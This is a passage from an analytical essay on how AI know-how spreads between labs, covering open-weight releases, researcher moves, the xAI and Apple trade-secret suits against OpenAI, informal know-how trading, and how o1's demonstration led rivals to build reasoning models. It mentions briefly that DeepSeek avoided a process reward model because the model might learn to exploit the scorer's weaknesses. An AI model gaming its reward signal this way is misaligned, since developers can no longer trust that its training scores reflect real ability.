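| DeepSeek Sparse Attention | DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, September 2025 | GLM-5, February 2026; A.X K2, August 2026 |
| Muon | Jordan and colleagues, late 2024 | Kimi K2, July 2025; GLM-5, February 2026; DeepSeek-V4, June 2026 |
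| Muon applied to each head | GLM-5, February 2026 | Kimi K3, July 2026; DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, September 2026 |

Publication order doesn't prove who copied whom. DeepSeek cites GLM-5 and K3 as further evidence that the per-head version works, not as the source of the idea. DeepSeek probably chose the method before Moonshot's report came out, since V4.1-Flash was trained on 45 trillion tokens and appeared only about two months after the report. Others were working on similar ideas. *When and Why Grouping Attention Heads Accelerates Muon Optimization* (2026) cites a related change from April 2026 in a public contest to train a small GPT model as fast as possible. It also reports that treating heads in groups of six worked best in its tests, so the labs may not have found the best version yet.

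The intervals in the table also do not measure the know-how lag, because they include the time each lab took to train and release a model. The table leaves out unpublished methods, and most of the companies in it release weights and reports as a matter of policy, so it shows how quickly know-how can spread when labs choose to share it.

### What closed labs can take from open ones

Companies that keep their weights private can read these reports too, and Epoch AI points out that big labs still follow the academic literature. Outsiders can't easily find out which ideas these companies have adopted. For example, they can't tell whether GPT or Gemini uses MLA.

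Closed labs may gain more from open releases than open labs. A closed lab can combine published methods with its own secret ones, while open labs have only the published methods and whatever they discover themselves. If a published method helps both equally, a lab with ten times the compute keeps its tenfold advantage.

Open releases also reduce the risk of trying something new. Epoch AI suggests that frontier labs may stick to proven recipes because a failed run costs them so much. The technical report *Kimi K3* (2026) credits K3's new architecture and better training and data recipes with making it about 2.5 times as efficient as K2 in turning compute into capability. A closed lab can download the model and test how good it is, but it would still have to find out how much of the gain came from the architecture and how much from data it doesn't have.

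Open labs also improve on one another's work. *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report* describes how Moonshot refined DeepSeek's method of balancing work among experts. Without balancing, some of K3's 896 experts would be overloaded while others sat idle. DeepSeek-V3 corrected imbalances in small fixed steps, whereas K3 calculates the correction directly from the scores that determine which expert gets each token. Moonshot also had K3 rewrite the software for DeepSeek Sparse Attention, cutting the software's running time by 55 percent. DeepSeek did not use Moonshot's balancing method in V4.1-Flash, though it may have settled that design too early to consider the method.

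### How secure the supply is

All this depends on companies continuing to release weights, and several have changed their minds. In July 2024 Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, argued in part of his essay "Open Source AI is the Path Forward" that outsiders would help improve Meta's models. But in 2026 Meta released Muse Spark without open weights, according to The Decoder's article *Meta's Muse Spark is its first frontier model*. Meta says the model matches Llama 4 Maverick with less than a tenth of the compute, but rivals can't download it to see what changed. Alexandr Wang, Meta's AI chief, said the company planned to open-source future versions.

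Epoch AI saw signs in April 2026 that Alibaba, which makes the widely used Qwen models, was also moving toward closed releases. Baidu had moved in the opposite direction with ERNIE 4.5, giving up its commitment to closed models and citing DeepSeek as a reason. The success of DeepSeek's R1 had already encouraged several Chinese labs to release their weights.

A company with a weaker model can attract users and outside help by making it open. That incentive may weaken as its models improve. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the average gap between the best open and closed models at four months in the first part of 2026, and a developer that caught up would have more to protect. A company can release weights but say little about how it made them, as Meta did with Llama 4.

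Governments could also restrict the release of open models. In July 2026, 25 companies, including Nvidia, Microsoft, IBM and Meta, signed an open letter urging the US Congress not to impose premature restrictions on such models. If new restrictions or a change of company policy stopped DeepSeek, Moonshot or Zhipu AI from publishing, rivals could still use MLA, GRPO and the repairs to Muon, which are already public. They would have to learn later methods some other way, such as by hiring the people who devised them.

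## Researchers who change employers, and what the law lets them take

A researcher who joins a rival lab brings knowledge that nobody can find in papers or extract from a model's weights. In California, where OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta have their headquarters, an employer can do very little to prevent this, though it can sue if the researcher takes files. The lab's loss therefore depends mostly on how much the researcher remembers and how much of that works elsewhere.

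### What a researcher takes and what stays behind

Much of the value of a researcher's know-how may lie in knowing what failed. Suppose a lab has 20 ideas for improving its next model, and testing each one takes 1 percent of its annual compute. A new recruit remembers that ten of them failed at their old lab. If the lab trusts the recruit's memory and skips those tests, it saves a tenth of its compute for the year, even if the recruit reveals no method that works. But an idea that failed with one lab's data and model design may succeed with another's. For example, multi-head latent attention did worse than the older design in Zhipu AI's first tests, but this changed when engineers applied the Muon optimizer differently. Someone who had left after the first tests would have wrongly concluded that latent attention was the worse design.

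Researchers also remember settings that work, such as how large the weight updates should be at each stage of training. Few could recite the full list, but someone who helped choose the settings knows which ones matter most and how to adjust them for a larger model.

Tacit knowledge, such as judgement about experiments, is harder to measure. A researcher who changes labs can use it immediately, on problems the old lab never faced.

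Researchers who change employers leave the code, data and internal tools behind. An engineer who helped write one training pipeline can write the next one faster, but may have to design it for different chips. Replacing the data can be expensive. Kan, Martin-Prin and colleagues (2026) report in *The Future of Meta Superintelligence*, an analysis from the research firm SemiAnalysis, that frontier labs will pay more than $5,000 for one decent coding task for reinforcement learning. A recruit might know exactly which kinds of task helped the old lab's model, but at that price 10,000 tasks would still cost the new employer over $50 million.

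Researchers who leave also lose access to colleagues who each know a different part of the system. Some solve this problem by moving in groups. John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for AlphaFold, left Google DeepMind for Anthropic in June 2026, and two other AlphaFold researchers soon followed, according to Nolan. In August Jeff Dean, Google's long-time chief scientist, left with three senior colleagues to start a company called Discovery Loop.

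After a researcher leaves, the old lab still has its methods and keeps improving them, but the researcher gains no more inside knowledge of them.

### What economists have measured

Economists call this learning by hiring, and most of their evidence comes from ordinary companies. Wang, Feng and Sun (2025), in *AI Spillover is Different*, used more than 460 million job records to follow AI workers among over 16,000 American companies from 2010 to 2023. They found that companies became more productive when they hired from companies that had invested in AI, and that the gain was two to three times as large as for traditional information technology. They cite Tambe and Hitt's (2014) estimate that, for traditional IT, companies hiring experienced staff gain the equivalent of 20 to 30 percent of the return that the original employers earned on their own investment. But hiring AI workers brought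 little benefit unless their previous employers had few layers of management and experimented rapidly. Frontier labs probably fit that description better than most companies. Still, few of the 16,000 companies train large models, and productivity measures a company's output, which may not reflect the quality of its models. Companies that are already improving may also attract better recruits, although the results held up when the researchers used differences in how states enforce non-compete agreements to help isolate the effect of hiring.

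### How many people move

The most detailed recent figures for the leading labs come from the data company Zeki, which in August 2026 used public information to track 20,900 people in research and advanced engineering jobs at ten companies. Nolan reports that in the second quarter of 2023, about 12 such people joined Google DeepMind for each one who left. By the third quarter of 2026, the ratio had fallen to about 2 to 1. In 2025, it was 3 to 1 at Meta, 5.7 to 1 at OpenAI and 22 to 1 at Anthropic.

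These ratios are better at showing which labs are attractive than how much know-how is leaking, because each person who leaves takes know-how along, however many others arrive. DeepMind's ratio could have fallen because it hired fewer people, because more left, or both. Anthropic's is high partly because its research and engineering staff has grown by about 152 percent a year since 2022, compared with 97 percent at OpenAI and 27 percent at DeepMind.

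Of the people who left DeepMind in the 12 months before Zeki's analysis, 60 percent went to three direct competitors: 25 percent to Anthropic, 21 percent to Meta and 14 percent to OpenAI. Some of them presumably knew about work still under DeepMind's publication embargo.

Zeki also found that 19.2 percent of the people who left DeepMind specialised in large language models and systems that handle several kinds of data, compared with 15.6 percent of its new staff. Nolan describes this as a net loss, but the percentages compare shares, not numbers of people. If two people joined for each one who left, DeepMind gained about 31 of these specialists for every 19 it lost, so it was still adding expertise in language models while some of that expertise went to its rivals.

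The data may miss people who reveal little about their jobs online. They also exclude managers and executives, who may know less about the details of a training run but more about which projects the lab considers promising. And they don't show what anyone had been working on.

*Understanding Interfirm AI Talent Flow Networks through Online Professional Profiles* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reconstructed moves between companies in the United States, Europe and Southeast Asia from 2010 to 2022. It found that AI hiring became more concentrated. The top tenth of recruiting companies received 55.8 percent of the AI workers who moved in 2010 and 73 percent in 2022. Hiring for other kinds of work was even more concentrated, with the top tenth receiving about 83 percent throughout.

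But the companies at the centre of the AI network changed often. The researchers used PageRank, which ranks a company highly if it receives workers from other highly ranked companies. In the United States, on average, 72.6 percent of the companies in the top tenth were still there a year later, compared with 90.5 percent in the network for other work. In Southeast Asia the figures were 32 percent and 79.8 percent. A company that has attracted many AI workers seems to find it easier to attract more, but it may not stay at the centre.

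A company's position in the network was also related to its value. A one-standard-deviation rise in its AI ranking was associated with an enterprise value about 2.3 percent higher the following year, after allowing for the size of its workforce and assets. Recruits may have brought valuable knowledge, or they may have chosen companies whose prospects were already improving.

Li and colleagues have no data on the hiring race that followed ChatGPT's release in late 2022. They also identified AI jobs by matching keywords in job titles and descriptions, so their ten most central American companies include JPMorgan Chase, Walmart and General Motors. Their findings describe the wider market for AI skills, and movement among frontier labs may differ.

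### Meta's attempt to hire its way to the frontier

Meta has made the most expensive attempt to improve an AI lab by hiring. Its Llama 4 models did poorly in independent tests when they came out in April 2025. Yann LeCun, then the company's chief AI scientist, later said that Meta's published results "were fudged a little bit". In June 2025 Meta spent $14.3 billion on a 49 percent stake in Scale AI, a company that prepares training data, and hired its chief executive, Alexandr Wang, to lead a new unit called Meta Superintelligence Labs.

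Meta then recruited staff from its rivals. Kan and colleagues cite reports that it had hired at least 14 researchers by the end of June, most from OpenAI and a few from Anthropic and Google. Williams (2026), in *Meta is back in the LLM game after a year-long break*, writes that it had recruited more than 50 by August and mentions a reported offer of $250 million to a 24-year-old. OpenAI's research chief wrote to staff that it felt "as if someone has broken into our home and stolen something".

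In October Meta laid off about 600 people from its older AI units. By the end of December the new team had finished pretraining a model codenamed Avocado. Meta had planned to release it in March but held it back because it did worse than rivals' models in internal tests of reasoning, coding and writing. On 8 April 2026 the company released Muse Spark, its first reasoning model.

Muse Spark was competitive but not the best. Meta reported that it scored 89.5 percent on GPQA Diamond, a test of PhD-level reasoning. *Meta unveils Muse Spark, its first AI model since hiring Alexandr Wang* (Kahn, 2026) gives scores of 92.7 percent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, 92.8 for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and 94.3 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. Muse Spark beat all three on a difficult health test, but Kan and colleagues found that it trailed the open-weight models DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K2.6 on most benchmarks.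 The developers of those two models have less compute than Meta and publish many of their methods, so Meta could have learned a good deal about building a better model just from their reports.

Meta said it had rebuilt its training software and methods from the ground up over nine months. It credited its tenfold reduction in compute from Llama 4 Maverick to improvements in architecture, optimization and data curation. Outsiders can't check how much older code the team kept, or which improvements came from recruits.

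The tenfold saving may also be less impressive than it sounds. Muse Spark came out a year after Maverick, and Epoch AI's guess is that methods across the field improve tenfold a year. If that is right, Meta only kept pace with the field, starting from a model that had disappointed people. If methods improve only threefold a year, Meta made a little over two years' progress in one, and more of the gain could be due to the recruits. In either case, public methods could account for part of the gain, since Moonshot had published its tests of Muon and DeepSeek had described multi-head latent attention by the time the new team began work.

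Meta's next models came closer to the frontier. In July 2026 it released Muse Spark 1.1, which Kan and colleagues judged, after a brief test, to be roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 for general work as an agent. The original Muse Spark had trailed Opus 4.6 on science questions in April, but Anthropic had since released newer models. Weiss (2026), in *Meta releases latest update of AI model Muse Spark*, notes that version 1.1 was still behind Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 on one coding measure.

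In October Meta launched two larger models, Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full, which it called its most capable yet (Meta, *Muse Wonder*, 2026). Muse Wonder Full scored 56 and Muse Wonder 52 on the Intelligence Index, which the independent tester Artificial Analysis compiles from several benchmarks. The leader, Claude Opus 5.5, scored 58 (Hindustan Times, *Meta believes Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full models have touched the frontier*).

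Two weeks later Artificial Analysis (2026) rebuilt the index, basing 60 percent of it on tests whose questions or answers are private. Claude Opus 5.5 again scored 58, but Muse Wonder scored 44, so it trailed by 14 points instead of 6. Meta may have prepared its models too narrowly for public tests, as it did with Llama 4. But the revision also widened the gap between the best open-weight models and the leader from 3 points to 12, so the new index may simply give more weight to skills that the leading labs are better at teaching.

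Meta's newest model, Muse Ember, is small and cheap. Artificial Analysis' *Meta's Muse Ember is the cheapest model scoring 36* (9 November 2026) reports that it matched Claude Haiku 5.5 at about a third of the cost per task, 14 cents against 41. The difference could come from better methods for training or running a model, or from low prices, since the cost per task depends on what Meta charges. Mark Zuckerberg had promised "aggressive pricing" for Muse Spark 1.1.

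These results don't show how much of Meta's recovery came from know-how its recruits brought with them. Meta was also spending heavily on chips. It trained the Muse Wonder models at Prometheus, a data centre that draws about a gigawatt of power, and Kan and colleagues projected that by the end of 2026 Meta would have more AI compute than either OpenAI or Anthropic, though it would use some of it for advertising and recommendations. In May 2026 it assigned about 3,000 engineers to make tasks for reinforcement learning. It also began recording some employees' computer work, which could help it build more realistic tasks. With these resources, Meta would probably have improved a good deal even if it had hired nobody from OpenAI.

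The recruits also did new work at Meta, which paid for their talent as well as what they already knew. When an experienced researcher fixes a training problem in a week, they may be remembering a solution from their last job or thinking of one for the first time, and they may not be sure which. An unpublished OpenAI technique in a Meta model would be better evidence that know-how had moved between the labs, but outsiders can't readily check for one because Meta has kept Muse Spark's weights private.

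Hiring didn't give Meta its rivals' abilities at once. Even with dozens of experienced recruits and plenty of chips, Meta needed about nine months to produce a model that still trailed the leaders, and about 15 months to get within a few points of them on the older index. In April, Williams suspected that the weak point was post-training, because Anthropic and OpenAI are especially good at shaping a model's character and judgement, and thought it unclear whether money could buy that skill. If Williams is right, the know-how that is hardest to write down may also be the hardest to transfer between labs, perhaps because it belongs to a team more than to any one member.

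Recruits can also leave again. Meta hired three members of OpenAI's compute team in April 2026, and by July one had quit over the culture of the infrastructure organisation. According to Zeki, Meta lost one researcher or engineer for every three it hired in 2025, the year of its major recruiting drive. The layoffs presumably account for some of those departures.

### What California lets an employee take

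In many places, a non-compete clause can stop employees from working for a competitor for some time after they leave. Section 16600 of California's Business and Professions Code voids these clauses. According to a lawyer's commentary on Mondaq, since January 2024 California law has also voided clauses signed in other states, allowed employees to sue, and required employers to tell their staff that existing clauses are void.

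California also rejects the doctrine of inevitable disclosure. In states that accept it, a company can argue that a former employee will inevitably use its secrets because the new job is so similar to the old one. In California the company has to show that someone actually acquired, disclosed or used a secret. An earlier commentary on Mondaq traces this rule to *Whyte v. Schlage Lock* (2002), in which the court reasoned that inevitable disclosure would turn ordinary employment agreements into non-compete clauses.

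An engineer may use general skill and experience in a new job, but may not take the old employer's source code. A specific method can remain a trade secret even if the engineer has memorised it, but to win a case, the former employer must prove that the method was used or disclosed after the engineer left.

Proving that a rival has used a stolen method is especially difficult with AI. A company may notice a rival calling customers from a stolen list, but if a researcher takes a method for filtering training text, the only sign may be that the rival's next model is slightly better, which could have many other causes. The proof is on the rival's servers, and a court won't usually order the rival to hand it over until the accuser has made a plausible case without it. Beck Reed Riden's *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation* considers how a company could show that a stolen method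 had shaped a frontier model. The best-known case of this kind ended before the court had to answer that question.

### xAI v. OpenAI

Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, now part of SpaceX, sued OpenAI in September 2025. xAI alleged that eight of its engineers and executives had left for OpenAI in quick succession that summer, and that several of them had been in touch with the same OpenAI recruiter through Signal, an encrypted messaging app. It accused two of its former engineers, Xuechen Li and Jimmy Fraiture, of taking source code and other confidential material around the time they accepted OpenAI's offers.

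Judge Rita Lin dismissed xAI's complaint against OpenAI in February 2026 but allowed xAI to revise it. She found that the complaint described what the employees had done before they joined OpenAI, but not what OpenAI had done. xAI did not allege that OpenAI had received the stolen material, put it into its systems or made a job conditional on getting it.

An early win in a separate suit against Li had made xAI's case against OpenAI harder. The court had barred Li from working at OpenAI until xAI confirmed that he had deleted its information, and OpenAI then withdrew his job offer. Since Li never started work there, xAI had little basis for arguing that OpenAI had used anything he took.

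xAI asked for six months to look for more evidence, but Lin refused. The company's revised complaint centred on a presentation that Li had given while OpenAI was recruiting him. xAI alleged that Li had disclosed the reinforcement learning and post-training techniques behind Grok 4, the model it released in July 2025, and that he had displayed or read out a slide marked "confidential". According to ARY News' *US judge dismisses Musk's xAI trade secret lawsuit against OpenAI*, xAI said that OpenAI had wanted secrets related to that release.

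On 15 June 2026 Lin dismissed the case with prejudice, so xAI cannot file the same claims again. The Straits Times' *OpenAI wins dismissal of trade secret lawsuit by Elon Musk's xAI* (2026) reports that she thought it would be "futile" for the company to continue. In her view, xAI had not shown that OpenAI knew, or had reason to know, that it was hearing trade secrets. OpenAI's engineers might have thought that "confidential" referred to the recruitment process. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* explains that she also thought OpenAI had not encouraged theft by asking a recruit to talk about past work, which is a routine part of hiring.

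Lin also ruled that xAI's claim would fail even if Li had disclosed secrets, because OpenAI had only passively received them. Under the federal Defend Trade Secrets Act, a company can be liable for acquiring, disclosing or using a secret, and Lin held that acquiring one requires active conduct. Her ruling doesn't permit a company to use a secret that it knows a candidate should not have revealed, but the candidate's former employer would still have to find evidence of that use.

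Under this ruling, a lab runs little legal risk when its interviewers ask ordinary questions and a candidate says too much. A lab interviews many more people than it hires, so it may learn something about a rival's methods from candidates who never join. Nobody has measured how much candidates give away. Most candidates have good reasons to be careful, since they can be liable themselves and a prospective employer may not want to hire someone who reveals secrets easily.

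xAI filed a notice appealing the dismissal to the US Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit, MLex reported on 13 July (*xAI appealing dismissal of trade-secret lawsuit against OpenAI*, 2026). OpenAI sought about $1 million of its legal fees from xAI, but a judge refused on 30 September, finding that xAI's claims, though unsuccessful, were not "objectively specious" (Konnath, 2026, *OpenAI Loses $1M Fee Award After Defeating SpaceXAI Suit*). In June, xAI's separate suit against Li and an FBI investigation were both still under way, according to heise online's *AI secrets*.

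### Apple v. OpenAI

Apple sued OpenAI on 10 July 2026, less than a month after xAI's defeat, with much more specific allegations. It accuses Chang Liu, a former engineer, of keeping a company laptop, using a software bug to get into Apple's network after he left, and downloading dozens of confidential files while he worked for OpenAI. It says that Tang Tan, a former Apple vice president who is now OpenAI's chief hardware officer, used Apple's internal project names in interviews and told candidates to bring actual parts and prototypes. It also alleges that OpenAI got one of Apple's suppliers to carry out a secret metal-finishing technique by misleading it into thinking Apple had agreed.

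If these allegations are true, OpenAI's managers asked for particular secrets rather than just listening, and one of its employees went back to get more. According to Mondaq's commentary on the two cases, Apple alleges the active conduct that was missing from xAI's complaint. The commentary also notes that OpenAI can cite a 2020 case that Apple won, in which a California court held that employees may use their own knowledge for a new employer.

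OpenAI denies the allegations and says Apple is trying to discourage its staff from leaving. At a hearing on 14 October, Judge Edward Davila said he was "highly likely" to issue an injunction. OpenAI then agreed not to use the alleged secrets while the case continues, and to collect forensic copies of 14 employees' devices (The Straits Times, *OpenAI vows not to use trade secrets allegedly taken from Apple*). On 27 November OpenAI filed counterclaims. It says Apple rehired someone who had spent six months at OpenAI and seen details of an unreleased device. Apple denies using that person to get confidential information. Davila has set the trial for 19 July 2027 (Sellers, 2026, *A trial date is set in Apple and OpenAI's ongoing legal battle*).

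The case is about consumer devices, so it is a poor guide to how a court would treat methods for training models. Batteries, prototypes and downloaded files leave evidence that a lawyer can show to a judge, but a remark that a certain change to the optimizer didn't work leaves almost none. Even Apple has not tried to stop most of its former staff from working for OpenAI. It has sued two of them, while more than 400 work there, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Vs Apple Explained*.

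### Notice periods in Britain

British employers can also delay a researcher's move to a rival. English courts have long been willing to enforce a non-compete clause if it goes no further than necessary to protect the employer's legitimate interests, such as trade secrets. An employer can also put a departing employee on garden leave, paying them through a long notice period while keeping them out of the office and any new job. Google DeepMind is headquartered in London, so it has options there that its Californian rivals lack at home.

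Researchers on garden leave still remember their old lab's methods, but those methods lose value while they wait. Over six months, the old lab will become 1.7 times as efficient if its methods improve threefold a year, and 3.2 times as efficient if they improve tenfold. The lab pays six months' salary for no work and risks putting off recruits who don't want to be idle. Judgement about experiments probably goes out of date more slowly than any particular method, so a long garden leave does less to protect it.

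## Conversation, rumour and copying from a demonstration

Engineers at rival companies sometimes tell each other how to solve problems. A lab can also learn from a rival that explains nothing, because a model with a new ability proves that the ability is achievable. Neither route leaves many records. The best studies of technical talk between rivals come from the steel industry, and much of the evidence about AI labs is second-hand.

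### Why engineers help their competitors

The classic account of how engineers at rival firms share know-how is *Cooperation Between Rivals*, a book chapter by the economist Eric von Hippel (1988) that follows a 1987 article. An engineer who is stuck calls somebody at another firm who may know the answer, often a person they met at a conference. The person called helps if they judge that the information is useful but not vital to their own employer, and that the caller is likely to have something to offer later. Nobody keeps a tally, but the caller feels obliged to return the favour.

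Von Hippel interviewed managers at 11 American minimill companies, which make steel by melting scrap. Managers at ten of them said their staff routinely traded know-how, sometimes with direct competitors. Some firms had trained a competitor's workers for free or sent people to help set up its equipment. The exception, Quanex, said it had nothing to learn from the others.

A simple model shows how two firms can both gain from trading secrets. Suppose each has one secret that the other lacks. A secret is worth *R* to a firm even if the other firm has it too, and an extra Δ*R* if the other firm doesn't. If they trade, each has two shared secrets, worth 2*R*. If they don't trade, each has one exclusive secret, worth *R* + Δ*R*. Trading is therefore better for both whenever *R* is greater than Δ*R*.

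If *R* is 10 and Δ*R* is 4, for example, each firm gets 20 if they trade and 14 if they both stay silent. A firm that listens but tells nothing gets 24 and leaves the other with 10, so both are tempted to cheat. But a firm that cheats can't expect help next time, which discourages cheating. If Δ*R* is 15, however, each firm gets 25 from silence and only 20 from trading, so neither should talk.

The value of keeping know-how exclusive can change quickly. Aerospace engineers told von Hippel and his students that they shared most know-how freely, stopped when their firms were about to compete for an important government contract, and started again afterwards. Exclusivity is worth more just before a bid because a competitor doesn't have time to work out the same know-how for itself.

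Engineers can also misjudge what a secret is worth. One minimill earned an extra $140 a ton for several years because no other minimill could roll a particular shape of steel. Then its production staff explained the technique to a competitor at an industry meeting, and its sales department was furious.

Schrader (1990), in *Informal Technology Transfer Between Firms*, tested the theory by surveying 294 technical managers in the American steel industry. In the previous year, 83 percent had given technical information to someone at another steel firm. Schrader asked half the managers about the last request they had granted and the other half about the last one they had refused. They were more likely to help if they expected a favour in return and the person asking was technically capable. They were less likely to help a direct competitor, or to give away something important that the other firm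 couldn't easily get elsewhere. Even so, in about 29 percent of the cases where they helped, the other firm was probably a competitor.

These managers were describing their own behaviour, and few people would admit to giving away something that hurt their employer. But if they were mostly right, talk between rivals harms firms less than it seems to. Mansfield found that rivals learned the details of a new product or process within about a year, and treated this as leakage. Von Hippel pointed out that firms may have traded some of this information for something in return.

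### Would AI researchers trade?

There seems to be no survey like Schrader's of AI researchers. If von Hippel's model applies to them, they would probably help each other with a bug in widely used software, which any competent team could fix in a few days, but keep quiet about a method that halves the cost of training and that rivals might not find for a year. Many cases fall in between. For example, a remark that an approach isn't worth trying may seem harmless to the speaker but save the listener weeks of experiments.

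Steel differs from AI in ways that could weaken the comparison. The minimills were improving a mature technology in small steps, and their top managers generally knew about the trading of know-how and approved of it. Von Hippel found that engineers in some other industries were more secretive, and that their managers didn't always approve. AI researchers who discuss unpublished methods with a rival presumably risk their managers' disapproval too. They may still gain personally, since a reputation for being helpful and well informed can lead to a better job.

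Trading also excludes people who have nothing to offer in return, whereas a published paper is available to everyone. If researchers at a few leading labs trade with each other, those labs could stay level while everyone else falls behind. Similarly, Epoch AI argues that know-how spreading between neighbours probably favours the labs in the San Francisco Bay Area, which already have the most compute.

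### What insiders know

In May 2026, Redwood Research, a nonprofit that works on AI safety, published *How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI company?* by Buck and Anders. In it, Buck compares having a job at a frontier lab, with access to its private information, to having a crystal ball that reveals everything Buck would otherwise know some months from now. Buck guesses that the two would be equally useful if the crystal ball looked about 2.5 months ahead.

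Buck reached this figure by considering what insiders know about safety work, the abilities of new models, and algorithms and architecture. The AI company staff Buck asked gave a similar median answer. But Buck didn't track how long particular secrets took to get out, is "not very sure" of the result, and would like someone to survey this properly. The figure is one informed person's judgement, and other informed people might put it much higher or lower.

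It is also an estimate of something other than the know-how lag between labs. Buck was asking about information that helps make AI safe, and considers algorithmic secrets the least important kind for that purpose. In Buck's view, none of the publicly known architecture changes since the first GPT matters much for understanding whether a model will behave as its developers intend. A competitor would have other priorities, and would have been glad to learn early about DeepSeek's multi-head latent attention, which saves a great deal of memory but has little to do with safety.

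Buck is an unusually well-connected outsider. Researchers at frontier labs often talk to Buck, and some occasionally volunteer what seem to be important commercial secrets, so a person who only reads papers would be further behind. Labs also keep some projects from most of their own staff, and someone who joins OpenAI doesn't automatically learn Anthropic's secrets.

Buck's experience suggests that rumours travel between labs. Some companies are good at following gossip about their competitors, and Buck often hears about one company from friends at another. This fits the view of the experts at RAND's workshop that a short, powerful idea could leak through conversation.

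However, even a very valuable idea can fail to spread through gossip. Buck has heard that OpenAI initially assumed, wrongly, that other companies already knew about using reinforcement learning to train models to reason in written steps. Those companies learned a good deal more when OpenAI released a product.

### What a demonstration gives away

Suppose a lab is considering a $100 million research project that would be worth $300 million if it succeeded. The lab puts the chance of success at one in five, which makes the project worth $60 million on average, so it spends the money elsewhere. Then a rival releases a model that does what the project was meant to achieve. The lab still doesn't know how the rival did it, but it now puts its own chance of success at four in five. Even if success is worth only $150 million to the second company to achieve it, the project is now worth $120 million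 on average, which is more than it would cost.

Epoch AI calls this a "four minute mile" effect, after the running record that many people had thought unbreakable. GPT-3 seems to have had this effect on DeepMind. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has complained that following is much easier than leading. International Intrigue's *Did China just dethrone OpenAI* quotes a post in which he called it "(relatively) easy to copy something" that is known to work.

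A demonstration can also show rival labs which research direction to pursue. When OpenAI announced its first reasoning model, o1, in *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), it disclosed that large-scale reinforcement learning had taught the model to use a chain of thought, the written steps it works through before answering. Two graphs showed its accuracy rising with more of this training and with more time to think. On AIME, a difficult mathematics exam for American high-school students, o1 solved 74 percent of the problems on the first attempt, compared with 12 percent for GPT-4o.

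A competitor could tell from this which stage of training to work on, that using more compute there would help, and how large an improvement to aim for. OpenAI didn't publish the training method. It also hid the model's raw reasoning and showed users a summary instead, partly to protect its competitive advantage.

Outsiders guessed at how o1 worked. Interconnects' *Reverse engineering OpenAI’s o1*, written soon after the release, suggested that the model generated several candidates for each step of its reasoning and rated them before going on. It also suggested that OpenAI had trained o1 with process reward models, which score every step and not just the final answer. On this view, an open copy would be harder to build than a copy of ChatGPT had been. *o1 a technical primer* set out four hypotheses.

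DeepSeek used a much simpler approach to train R1-Zero, an experimental model described in *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo et al., 2025). The company rewarded the model for correct final answers and for presenting its reasoning in the right format. It used its own GRPO method but no process reward model, because R1-Zero might have learned to exploit the weaknesses of such a scorer, and retraining the scorer would have taken more compute. R1-Zero's score on AIME rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent during training.

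Outsiders still don't know how closely this resembles what OpenAI did. But DeepSeek could match o1's results without an accurate account of o1, because OpenAI had already announced what DeepSeek needed to know, which was that reinforcement learning could greatly improve reasoning.

### How reasoning models spread

Reports of an OpenAI project called Q* came out in November 2023, during a struggle over the company's leadership. They described a model that could solve certain mathematical problems with enormous computing resources. OpenAI released o1-preview ten months later.

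| Date | Event | Months from o1-preview |
|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | First reports of Q* at OpenAI | 10 before |
| 12 September 2024 | OpenAI releases o1-preview | 0 |
| November 2024 | Moonshot AI announces k0-math; DeepSeek releases a preview of R1 | 2 after |
| December 2024 | OpenAI releases the full o1; Google releases an experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Flash that reasons | 3 after |
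| 20 January 2025 | DeepSeek releases R1; Moonshot releases Kimi k1.5 | 4 after |
| February 2025 | Anthropic releases Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 5 after |

The early followers were weaker than the original. In Moonshot's own tests, k0-math scored 90 percent as high as o1-mini, OpenAI's smaller reasoning model, on one set of hard mathematics problems and 83 percent as high on AIME, according to KrASIA's *Scaling law remains valid but priorities are shifting says Moonshot AI founder*. By January the gap had almost closed. *DeepSeek Sharpens Its Reasoning* reports that R1 beat o1 on five of 11 benchmarks in DeepSeek's tests. OpenAI had already announced o1's successor, o3, in December.

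DeepSeek therefore matched o1 about four months after OpenAI showed it to the public, but 14 months after the first reports of Q*. People who say that reasoning models spread in four months leave out the ten months before o1 was public. For most of that time, competitors could do little about OpenAI's advantage because they didn't know how promising the approach was.

The ten months are hard to interpret, though. In November 2023, OpenAI still had to turn an early result into a model that worked reliably and that it could afford to run for customers. The know-how lag began when OpenAI had a working method, and no public document gives that date.

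The followers had also done some of the work before September 2024. DeepSeek had published GRPO in February of that year, so it already had a suitable algorithm and people who knew how to use it. In December 2024 it finished DeepSeek-V3, the strong base model from which it trained R1. That training was cheap, at $294,000 on top of about $6 million for the base model, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*. A lab without a good base model would have taken longer and spent much more.

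According to Guo and colleagues, the essential ingredients are hard questions, a reliable way to check the answers, and enough compute for reinforcement learning. A frontier lab in late 2024 would have had the compute and could have assembled the questions fairly quickly.

Anthropic may have been much faster than its release date suggests. Epoch AI's essay mentions a rumour, which its writer found believable, that Anthropic reproduced the method within about two weeks of o1's announcement. Anthropic has not confirmed it, and "reproduced" could mean anything from a small experiment to a model as good as o1. If it is true, Anthropic knew how to train a reasoning model more than four months before it released one, and the dates in the table mostly show how long companies take to turn a method into a product.

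OpenAI kept its secret until it chose to release a model. The same was true of GPT-4, which OpenAI finished pretraining about seven months before the public saw it. Buck and Anders think that competition now forces labs to release new models sooner, which would also give rivals their demonstrations sooner. They add that a company with a secure lead might instead keep its best models for its own research, which would leave competitors with only rumours to go on.

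### When seeing the result is not enough

AlphaFold 2 shows how far a capable team can get from a demonstration and a rough description. In late 2020, Google DeepMind's system won a contest to predict the shapes of proteins by a wide margin. About seven months later, in July 2021, a group of academics published RoseTTAFold, their attempt at a similar system. They had built it without DeepMind's full paper, which came out the same day.

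They did know the outline of AlphaFold 2's design. The model took a set of related protein sequences and predicted the three-dimensional structure directly, using attention and a component that handled rotations of the molecule consistently. They didn't know the detailed architecture, the exact measure of error DeepMind used in training, or its other training techniques.

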